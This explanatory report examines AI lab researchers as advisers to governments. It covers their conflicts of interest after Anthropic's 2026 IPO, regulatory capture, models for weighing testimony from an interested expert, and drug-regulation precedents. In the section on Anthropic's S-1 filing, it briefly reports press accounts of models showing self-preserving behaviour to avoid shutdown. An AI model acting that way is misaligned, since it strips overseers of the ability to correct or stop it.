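# AI Company Researchers as Expert Advisers to Governments: Knowledge, Commercial Interest and Trust

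## What AI lab researchers know that governments do not, and what they stand to gain

Governments writing rules for artificial intelligence get much of their technical advice from employees of the companies those rules will bind. A handful of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks in many fields. These firms are called frontier developers, or labs, and their scientists and engineers are called lab researchers. Lab researchers testify before legislatures, brief officials in private, help write scientific assessments, sign public warnings about their own products and sometimes take government jobs.

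Officials consult AI company researchers because the researchers know things about the models that governments need to know and mostly cannot find out alone. The researchers are also paid by, and often own shares in, companies whose value depends on what officials decide. They therefore have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or other stake that could bias their judgement or their choice of what to say, even if it has not affected their advice.

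### What only the companies know

Lab staff have first-hand knowledge of four things that outsiders see partly, late or never:

- Unreleased models. Between the end of training and public release, only the staff and those they admit can use a model. An official who tries the public product learns what the company could do some time ago.
- Training methods. The data, computing power and techniques behind a model bear on what the next one will be able to do and how easily a rival could copy it.
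- Internal test results. At release a developer usually publishes a system card, a document that reports its own tests of the model. The developer chooses the tests and decides which results to print.
- Incidents. When a model does something harmful or unexpected during training, testing or use inside the company, the staff find out first and may be the only people who find out.

Government testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute narrow the gap between what AI companies and governments know about some models. The gap was wide in early 2024, when Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy specialists for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Interviewees complained that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies kept quiet about what their training data contained. They also said some companies claimed to have no information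 about their data suppliers' labour practices, a claim that officials have little means of checking.

Anthropic's stock-market filing shows the gap in late 2026 between what the company and governments knew about its models. On 26 October Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed a Form S-1, the registration statement that a company submits to the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The section on risks runs to about 94 pages, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. In it, Anthropic wrote that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", and press accounts of the filing add that some models had shown "self-preserving" behaviour to avoid being shut down. Officials can read these warnings, but to learn which models behaved this way, how often and under what conditions, they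 have to rely on the company's reports or test the models themselves. They can test an unreleased model only if the company gives them access.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to use its AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If he is right, Anthropic has good reason to use its newest models for its own research before it sells them. The models that matter most to a regulator would then be ones that the public cannot yet use. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic played down the danger of the technology for investors. That is one reader's judgement, but it points to a difficulty for officials, because a company can describe the same model differently to different audiences, and only its staff can say which description is most accurate.

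### What they stand to gain

Shares now tie AI lab employees to their employers far more than salaries do. Anthropic's stock began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined stake of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each at the offer price of $83.

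Employees' holdings vary widely around the average, and nobody outside the company knows exactly how they are distributed. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports that Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that about 5,100 employees, or 96% of the staff, held more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, used a lower valuation of the company and estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested shares. Both figures come from models. The filing itself gives firmer numbers. At the end of September, holders of stock options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion was on options that had vested and could already be exercised.

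These sums move with the share price. The stock opened at $111.50 and closed its first day at $97.17, so the average employee's stake lost about $7.5 million on paper that day. A new law that moved the price by 10% would change the value of the average stake by more than $4 million. Staff cannot sell all their shares at once. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. Co-founders and the largest holders may have to wait up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

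Anthropic is the best-documented case because it recently had to publish its accounts. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* described a race to the stock market that also included OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. SpaceX listed that month.

The firm as a whole also has a competitive stake. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, compared with revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. A company in this position needs to grow fast, and a rule that delayed a new model by several months would hurt it badly, even more if rivals abroad did not have to wait.

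The details of the rules therefore matter. Some of the specialists whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act by seeking a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher threshold of computing power, so that fewer models would count as advanced. Another interviewee suggested that a large company may instead want the law to make its existing practices compulsory for everyone, because its competitors would have to pay to catch up. Owning shares can thus give an employee a reason to favour either stricter or looser rules, and an official cannot tell which from ownership alone.

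Some of this wealth will be given away. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* that the seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* describes a scheme in which the company adds up to three shares for each share an early employee pledges. Such pledges weaken the motive of personal gain, but donors still have as much interest in a high share price, because it makes their gifts worth more.

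Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised on listing day that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects four of its seven directors. But the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. It is too early to tell whether the company will keep Amodei's promise.

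### Who is speaking

People at AI labs differ in what they know and what they could lose, but officials often hear their opinions described as "the company's view" or "what the experts at the labs think".

Executives know what the company will build next, when it plans to release it, and what it would give up for safety. They have the largest stakes and the most control. The title of Gerut (2026) gives the size of the Anthropic founders' holding: *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. Some executives are also respected scientists. Christopher Olah, one of the seven, made his name with research into the inner workings of neural networks, so an official who consults him hears from both a leading expert and a controlling owner.

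Policy staff at AI companies are employed to persuade governments. They know the draft laws well but know their company's experiments mostly at second hand. Their commercial interest is at least obvious, so officials can treat them as advocates.

Safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities and for aims their makers did not intend. They are the people at a lab best placed to answer the questions officials most need to ask. They are also shareholders, and their job titles are a poor guide to how much they hold. "Being early is more important, in terms of a financial outcome, than being senior", Hill's chief executive Andrew Benson told reporters, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. A junior tester who joined in 2023 may have a larger stake than a head of policy who arrived in 2026, so officials would learn more about a witness's stake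 from the date of hire than from the rank.

Former staff no longer depend on the company for a salary or promotion, so their criticism often carries weight. But their inside knowledge ends when they leave and soon goes out of date. Many also keep their vested shares in the company, so they still have a financial interest in it. Staff who leave normally lose their unvested options, and at Anthropic the unvested gains came to about $46 billion in September. Benson said that the company had lost very few people and that staff understood what they could be giving up. Officials should therefore expect to hear from few recent leavers, whatever current staff may think.

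### Expert communities with an employer

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts that governments turn to when they are uncertain. In Peter Haas's standard 1992 definition, the members are professionals with recognised knowledge of an issue who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging which claims are valid, and a sense of what policy is for. Lab researchers fit much of this definition. They read the same papers and use the same methods, and many agree about which risks are serious.

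The rest of the idea fits less well when the experts work for a profit-making company. Shared standards of validity help when members can examine one another's evidence, but a lab researcher may have the decisive result and not be allowed to show it to anyone at a rival firm. Consensus is also harder to interpret. If ten researchers from one company agree, the evidence may have convinced them all, the company may have hired people who already thought so, or they may share an interest in the answer. Agreement between researchers at competing labs is better evidence, except on questions where all the labs want the same thing from the law.

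### When influence becomes capture

Critics often call the labs' influence on policy regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers through some identifiable mechanism. This definition excludes a good rule that a lab researcher persuaded a committee to adopt, and a bad law that a legislature wrote without help from industry. Wei and colleagues also call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical expertise.

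The hard part of the definition of capture is the public interest. When asked what the regulation of general-purpose AI should aim for, the interviewees named 14 different goals, some of which conflict. Two honest observers can therefore agree on everything a company did and still disagree about whether capture took place.

Wei and colleagues sort the mechanisms into groups. The one most relevant to expert advice is information capture, which works through the information officials use to make decisions. Industry can set the agenda by steering attention towards some problems and measurements and away from others. It can also withhold information, share it selectively, or send officials more than they can digest. None of this requires lying. A researcher may tell a committee only what he or she believes to be true, while the employer decides which researcher attends and which results are cleared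 for discussion. One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, recalled a hearing on cryptocurrency at which the industry's experts gave officials truly useful information "mixed in with things that fit the company's goals", much as AI labs do.

For the study, Wei conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people in government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. Interviewees described agenda-setting as an important mechanism in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, academic capture (influence on scholars who in turn advise governments) in 10 and information management in 9. Only one interviewee mentioned information overload. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Their main fear was weak regulation or none.

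The counts show what worried informed outsiders, and they warrant some caution. Wei showed each interviewee a table of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The team approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the people accused of managing information had no chance to dispute the accusation. Some of the evidence is also out of date. One interviewee argued that AI companies were not yet using regulation to shut out competitors because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully, but Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

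*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, including direct influence on policy, influence on public discourse and knowledge, and evasion of the law. The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 from a pool they had collected themselves and 75 from a sample of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. The results depended heavily on the source, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second. The labelling also involved considerable judgement. Two people read each article separately, and before discussing their answers they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100.

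Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not try to quantify how much capture occurs and cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. The second limitation matters most when their work is compared with the two-part definition. Their list includes hype about a technology and complaints of unfair treatment, which are forms of influence whatever the legislature later does. Wei and colleagues would count an instance towards capture only if it led to a policy against the public interest, and news reports written while the rules are still being negotiated can seldom show whether it did. Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture by AI companies as an emergency, while Wei and colleagues warn that accusations made during a regulatory debate can be premature.

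## How to weigh testimony from an expert with a stake

An official listening to a lab researcher usually cannot judge the science and often cannot see the evidence, but can still judge how far to believe the researcher. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson, without becoming an expert, can reasonably believe one expert over another when the two disagree. He named five things a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments by people who know the experts' abilities (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records. Each works differently when one of the experts is a lab employee.

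### What a layperson can go on

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a layperson has no way of knowing whether it is true. Most steps in a technical argument are esoteric, so a layperson can seldom judge the argument itself, but can watch experts debate it. If one expert answers every objection and the other cannot, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

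A lab employee has an unfair advantage in an exchange with an outside critic, because the critic cannot rebut confidential results. The exchange is a better test of the employee's testimony if the company gives the critic the same results beforehand.

Credentials are of limited help in weighing this testimony. Most lab researchers have excellent ones, which show that competent people trained them but not what their employers let them say.

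Information about an expert's interests is relatively easy to get. If two experts contradict each other and only one has a reason to mislead, a layperson with nothing else to go on should believe the other. Goldman stresses that interests also bias the opinions of sincere people. He cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap does not show that any single report was wrong, since companies may have funded studies of drugs they expected to do well, or left bad results unpublished. Either way, someone who read only the company-funded reports would think too well of new cancer drugs in general.

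Goldman finds bias harder to deal with when a whole field shares it. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may habitually overstate their results to outsiders, and then no colleague has a reason to correct them. Agreement between rival AI labs may reflect the same kind of shared bias.

Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others do not, particularly if the questions had many possible answers, making a lucky guess unlikely. Some claims by lab researchers can be checked in the same way. If a researcher predicts in January what a model due in the summer will be able to do, officials can check the prediction by the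 autumn, and an official who records such predictions will slowly learn whom to believe. Staff partly control the outcome, though, because they build the model and the company picks the release date. If a researcher predicts that some future model could cause a catastrophe, officials cannot check the prediction until it is too late.

### What a warning is worth

Agreement among experts is the remaining item on Goldman's list, and weighing it takes some arithmetic. Suppose an official thinks a new model has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous, and the company then warns that it is. How much should the warning change that estimate?

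An official who hears a company warn that a model is dangerous needs to know how often the company would warn about a safe one. Suppose the official's estimate that the model is dangerous starts at 0.2, and the company gains by warning, perhaps because fear brings it attention or burdens its rivals. It warns with probability 0.9 if the model is dangerous and 0.6 if it is safe. Out of 100 such models, it would warn about 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 48 of the 80 safe ones. Only 18 of those 66 warnings are correct, so the official's estimate should rise to about 0.27.

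Now suppose a false warning would delay the company's launch and lose it customers, so it warns about a safe model with probability 0.1. It then gives 18 correct warnings and 8 false ones, so a warning should raise the estimate to about 0.69, even if the company uses the same words in both cases.

Reassurances work the same way. The table assumes the same starting estimate of 0.2 throughout.

| The company | What it does | Probability if the model is dangerous | Probability if it is safe | Official's new estimate of danger |
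|---|---|---|---|---|
| gains by warning | warns | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| pays for false warnings | warns | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| gains by reassuring | reassures | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| pays for false reassurances | reassures | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| gains by reassuring | gives no reassurance | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| gains by warning | gives no warning | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.06 |

The last two rows show why officials should notice what a company leaves out. When a company profits from calling its models safe, officials learn more if it doesn't do so than if it does.

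A company can warn about 60% of its safe models without anybody lying, because its staff sincerely hold a low standard for what counts as dangerous.

The official also has to guess the company's motive. One who thinks the company is equally likely to gain from warning or to lose from false warnings should end up at a probability of about 0.39. An official who started at 0.02 would reach only about 0.16, even if the company was known to lose from false warnings, so two officials can agree about a company's honesty and still disagree about its model.

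### When ten researchers agree

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a warning is as evidence. It is the probability of a warning if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of a warning if the model is safe. The ratio is 1.5 for the company that gains by warning and 9 for the company that is harmed by false warnings. If ten researchers reached their views independently and each one's warning had a ratio of only 1.5, the ratios would multiply, and the official's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous would rise from 0.2 to about 0.94.

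Goldman showed that agreement can also add nothing. Once the first researcher has warned, the second one's agreement matters only if he or she is more likely to agree when the warning is true than when it is false. If the second researcher would agree with probability 0.8 in both cases, the additional likelihood ratio is 1 and the official's estimate does not change. The same is true if the probability is 0.4 in both cases, so the second researcher need not be a blind follower. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector", and ten researchers who all reflect one colleague in this way leave the official's estimate at 0.27.

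A second expert's opinion adds something if that expert ran a separate experiment, or found and answered objections the first had missed. Researchers at one lab often rely on the same internal results, so an official can ask each of them what they looked at that the others did not.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that laypeople may treat experts as independent until they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same person or group. AI researchers are very often influenced in this way too.

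In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle might fail because people choose whom to follow. If they are good at telling reliable colleagues from unreliable ones, a researcher's large following is evidence that the researcher is reliable. The objection has some force for scientists who are free to back anyone, but less for employees, whose employer chose them and decides which of them speak.

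*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and argues that philosophers should give up Goldman's question. Governments are in any case better placed to judge experts than the layperson Goldman describes. He assumed that limits of time, cost or ability keep laypeople from becoming experts before they have to decide, but a government can hire its own experts.

### Claims that nobody can check

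Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that speakers can make without giving anything up and that nobody can verify. Much of what company staff tell officials in private comes close to this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker and the listener want somewhat different things.

In a simple version of their model, a company knows how safe its AI system is, but the official does not. The safety level, θ, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The official decides how much freedom, a, to give the company. The official wants freedom to match safety and suffers a loss of (a − θ)². The company wants more freedom than that by a fixed amount b, its bias, and suffers a loss of (a − θ − b)².

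Exact reports cannot work. If officials believed any number they heard, a company with θ = 0.5 and b = 0.1 would report 0.6 and get what it wanted. Officials would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would add more, and soon officials could learn nothing from the numbers.

Coarse reports can be credible. When b = 0.1, for example, the company can report whether its system is below or above 0.3. Officials respond with the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A company whose θ is exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it does not care which message it sends. A company with a lower θ does better by saying "below", and one with a higher θ does better by saying "above", so neither gains by lying.

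The same reasoning gives the general limit on the number of messages. For the company to be indifferent at every boundary, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. With N messages, the extra lengths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, which must be less than the total length of 1. At b = 0.1, two messages are possible because they need only 0.4, while three would need 1.2. At b = 0.01, up to seven are possible. When b is 0.25 or more, only one is possible, and officials learn nothing from what the company says.

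The report that suits the company is also the vaguer one. "Below 0.3" is fairly precise, but "above 0.3" covers everything from a rather unsafe system to a perfectly safe one. Even so, with these two possible reports, the official's expected squared error is 63% lower than with no report.

The vagueness also hurts companies with very safe systems. Such a company gets 0.65 when it deserves nearly 1, so it would benefit from a way to prove its case. This gives honest companies their own reason to let in outside testers.

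The theorem still holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one. According to lecture notes from Columbia University, whenever N messages are possible, any smaller number is possible too, including one, which conveys nothing. So officials who expect to hear nothing useful can end up ignoring even a well-meaning expert.

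Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare cover two harsher cases. If the speaker and the listener have exactly opposed interests, talk conveys nothing useful. If the speaker wants the same decision whatever the truth is, as a company seeking a licence might, then in equilibrium every message it sends must get it an equally good result.

Real officials have to guess the expert's bias, b, which the model assumes they know. They may not even know whether it favors looser or stricter rules, since some companies want stricter rules than the official does.

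### Claims that somebody can check

The results change if a company can withhold information but cannot lie about it, for instance because officials can demand the original test records. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this case in 1981. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) places it at one end of a continuum, with cheap talk at the other.

If a safety test gives every model a grade from 1 to 5, a company with a 5 will publish it. Officials then know that a silent company has at most a 4, so companies with a 4 publish theirs to avoid looking worse than they are. Companies with a 3, and then those with a 2, publish for the same reason, until only companies with a 1 stay silent. A sceptical official can therefore treat silence as the worst possible grade. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that even an unsophisticated listener can learn the truth if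 several parties with opposed interests compete to inform them.

The argument fails in several situations that are common in AI:

- Publishing has a cost of its own. A result may help competitors or attackers, so a company with a good grade may still stay silent.
- Officials do not know which result the company would prefer them to see, so they do not know what to suspect.
- The listener is not sceptical enough.
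- Officials do not know whether the company ran the test at all.

Suppose test results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there is an even chance that the company never ran the test. Officials cannot assume the worst of a silent company, because it may have nothing to report. If they judge silence correctly, they will treat it as a result of about 0.41, and every company with a lower result will keep quiet and be taken for only slightly below average. If the chance that the company did not test falls to one in ten, the figure drops to about 0.24. Officials can therefore learn a lot if a company says plainly which tests it has run, even if they never see the scores.

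There is good evidence that people are not sceptical enough when an interested party withholds information. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had people play a game in which a sender could reveal a number or hide it, but could not misreport it. Senders revealed favourable numbers and hid less favourable ones, and on average they correctly predicted how receivers would react. Receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

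### Statements against interest

Courts have long assumed that people do not say damaging things about themselves unless they are true. American federal courts normally exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception if the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement so threatened the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if he or she believed it. In criminal cases, if the statement exposes the speaker to criminal liability, the court also requires circumstances that support its truth.

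The hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's own interest has a limit that officials would do well to copy. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a man caught with cocaine in his car told police that it belonged to someone else. The Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the remarks that incriminate the speaker, because people often mix truth with falsehood, and a confession does not make the parts that shift the blame more credible. Similarly, if a lab researcher says that the company's model behaved dangerously and that a particular law would solve the problem, the admission does not make the recommendation more credible.

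The exception also depends on what the speaker believed at the time. A remark that damages the speaker's interests is no evidence of candour if the speaker expected it to be harmless, or if it helps those interests more in another way. The dispute over the labs' own warnings about AI is mainly about whether the warnings help the labs more than they harm them. The relevant figure is the probability that the speaker would have made the remark anyway, which was 0.6 or 0.1 in the earlier example.

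Listeners give more weight to statements against interest even without a legal rule. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave school pupils an interview with either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal, who argued that the courts should have either more power or less. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, but at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found a similar effect in 1978 with a politician's speech about an environmental dispute. Readers thought him less biased, and agreed with him more, when he took a side they would not have expected given his background or audience. Anyone who knows this can exploit it by making a show of arguing against their own interest.

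### Honest but biased

People also distinguish between a dishonest speaker and a biased one. Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty reported experiments on this in 2020. In one, described by Courthouse News, 169 undergraduates read an invented story about aid workers deciding where to send help. Some learned that the worker who argued for one place had earlier ties to it. These students thought him as honest and expert as the others did, but more biased and therefore less credible. Wallace compared him to a grandmother who says her grandson is the best footballer around, a claim people doubt without thinking she is lying.

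The distinction between bias and bad character matters for lab researchers, because people who defend their testimony often respond to questions about bias by vouching for the researchers' character. An official can fully accept this and still give the testimony less weight.

### Does declaring an interest help?

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to declare it, so that listeners can discount what they hear. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that a declaration can make matters worse.

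In the experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University played a game with six jars of coins worth between $10 and $30. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, read the advice and guessed the value. They earned more for more accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in half of these cases the estimator saw a note in large type under the advice disclosing this incentive.

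The jars of coins were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested an average of $16.48, those with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Estimators who were told of the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more than those who weren't, but this didn't offset the extra $4 in the advice. Their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 for estimators who weren't told, and they earned $1.25 a round, compared with $1.59.

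Neither the extra discounting nor the fall in earnings was statistically significant, though the fall in earnings came close. The students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them closer to the truth. For that reason, Cain and his colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 261 people guessed the sale prices of four local houses. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and $200,384. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those who had to write out a declaration by hand suggested $255,394.

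Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested two explanations for why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Even advisers who are usually honest may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or may feel freer to mislead someone they have warned.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists one replication of the 2011 work, by Sunita Sah in 2019, and marks it as successful. Sah again found that advisers gave more biased advice after declaring their interest. Like the original team, she found little or no effect on how much listeners discounted the advice or how accurate they were, although the combined data from both studies showed that listeners lost money.

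Other experiments found the opposite. Church and Kuang, in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that investors did better with advisers' declarations of interest if they could also punish bad advisers, even though punishing cost them something. Koch and Schmidt found less bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, cite studies with both kinds of result.

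Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, try to explain why disclosure helped in some experiments but not in others. In the favourable experiments, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave advice outside it, so listeners could see afterwards that they had lied. In Church and Kuang's experiment, investors could choose to punish a bad adviser, and the penalty was then certain. Cain and Banker argue that real advisers seldom face such clear exposure or certain punishment, because their advice is usually defensible and their bias is usually unintentional. Cain is defending his own experiments, but Church and Kuang acknowledged the same limitation in theirs.

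If Cain and Banker are right, a declaration of interest is most useful when the witness makes claims that someone will later check, such as "The model failed this test in four runs out of ten." A judgement such as "We consider the remaining risk acceptable" can be biased without being provably wrong, and the declaration may encourage that bias.

Reputation does not reliably solve the problem either. In another coin-jar experiment, Deck and Tracy (*Keeping a Clean Reputation*) let advisers compete for clients. They found that concern for reputation restrained self-serving advice only when advisers did not have to declare their conflict of interest.

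Declaring an interest can also put pressure on the listener. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments in which people trusted advice less after a declaration but could feel more obliged to follow it, partly because rejecting it would look like an accusation. Cain and Banker add that the pressure eases when people can decide out of the adviser's sight. An official who questions a lab researcher in person would do better to decide after the researcher has left.

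The evidence is clearer on what should accompany a declaration of interest. Robertson, a law professor at the University of Arizona, found that declarations improved laypeople's decisions when they could also consult an adviser without a conflict. He also found that declarations may do harm when the conflicted adviser is right, because people discount good advice.

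## How regulators relied on industry scientists in drugs, nuclear power and fossil fuels

Governments relied on scientists with a stake in the outcome long before AI. Drug regulators judge medicines by trials that the manufacturers run. The US Atomic Energy Commission took its advice on reactor safety from laboratories whose budgets it controlled. Oil and chemical companies employed some of the researchers who worked out how those companies' products were affecting the atmosphere. In each case the record shows who held the knowledge, what interest distorted it, how the distortion came to light and how governments responded.

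### Drugs: the company runs the trials

In the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and works before selling it. Congress added the requirement to prove that a drug works in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of deaths and birth defects. Birhane and colleagues call the disaster a watershed for drug regulation. Because the burden of proof is on the company, it designs and pays for the trials and is the first to analyse the results. It therefore knows more about the drug than anyone else, and it earns nothing from the drug unless the FDA approves it.

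A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, measured the effect of this interest for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It combined 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Only four papers had usable data on harms, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

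The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (hiding from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment). But their written conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Lundh and colleagues infer a bias that the standard checks miss. For example, a company can test its drug against a weak dose of a rival, or choose the measure on which its drug does best. But companies may instead have funded trials of drugs they expected to succeed, as may also be true of the cancer-drug reports that Goldman cited. The pooled data cannot show which explanation is right.

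Companies can also leave trials unpublished. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the FDA, worked with colleagues to compare the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with what appeared in the journals. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the counts:

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
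| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The FDA reviewed 74 antidepressant trials and judged 38 of them (51%) positive. Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. The drugs looked 32% more effective in the published trials than in the full set. Turner could show this only because the companies had to submit all their trials to the FDA.

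Complete results can still mislead if the company does the analysis. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* reports that published analyses of antidepressants mostly left out patients who dropped out, some because the drug had failed or made them ill. The analyses companies must by law give the regulator include those patients. Some trial reports also recorded suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts under labels such as "emotional lability". A reader can catch this only by checking the records of individual patients. FDA statisticians can do so because companies submit patient-level data and the agency reruns the main analyses itself.

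When a company registers a trial in a public database and names the main outcome it will measure, outsiders can later see whether the trial disappeared or the outcome changed. The United States opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. A 2007 law and a 2016 rule require companies to register covered trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to report summary results within 12 months of the trial's main completion date (*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*). Most of the more than 500,000 studies listed by July 2024 fell outside these requirements, including all phase 1 drug trials, the earliest tests in people (*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*).

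Reporting has improved since Turner's first comparison. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for newer antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. They found that companies had published all the favourable trials and had faithfully published just under half of the unfavourable ones, a much larger share than before.

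Officials can also compare what a company tells the public with what the regulator told the company. When the FDA turns a drug down, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing its reasons, and for decades it kept these letters secret. Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of them with the companies' press releases. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 nothing in the release matched the letter, according to The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015). The releases included 93 of the FDA's 687 criticisms, or 14%, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, and only one company mentioned this in its release. The FDA began publishing the letters in 2025.

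### Who pays the regulator

Drug companies have helped to pay for the FDA's reviews since 1992, when Congress allowed it to charge them fees. Fees supply $1.81 billion of the $2.50 billion budget for human drugs in 2026, or 73%, up from 66% in 2021, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). A company pays for a review whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and the money funds more reviewers and faster decisions. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's lobby group, credits the fees with largely ending the "drug lag", the period when new medicines reached Americans later than patients abroad.

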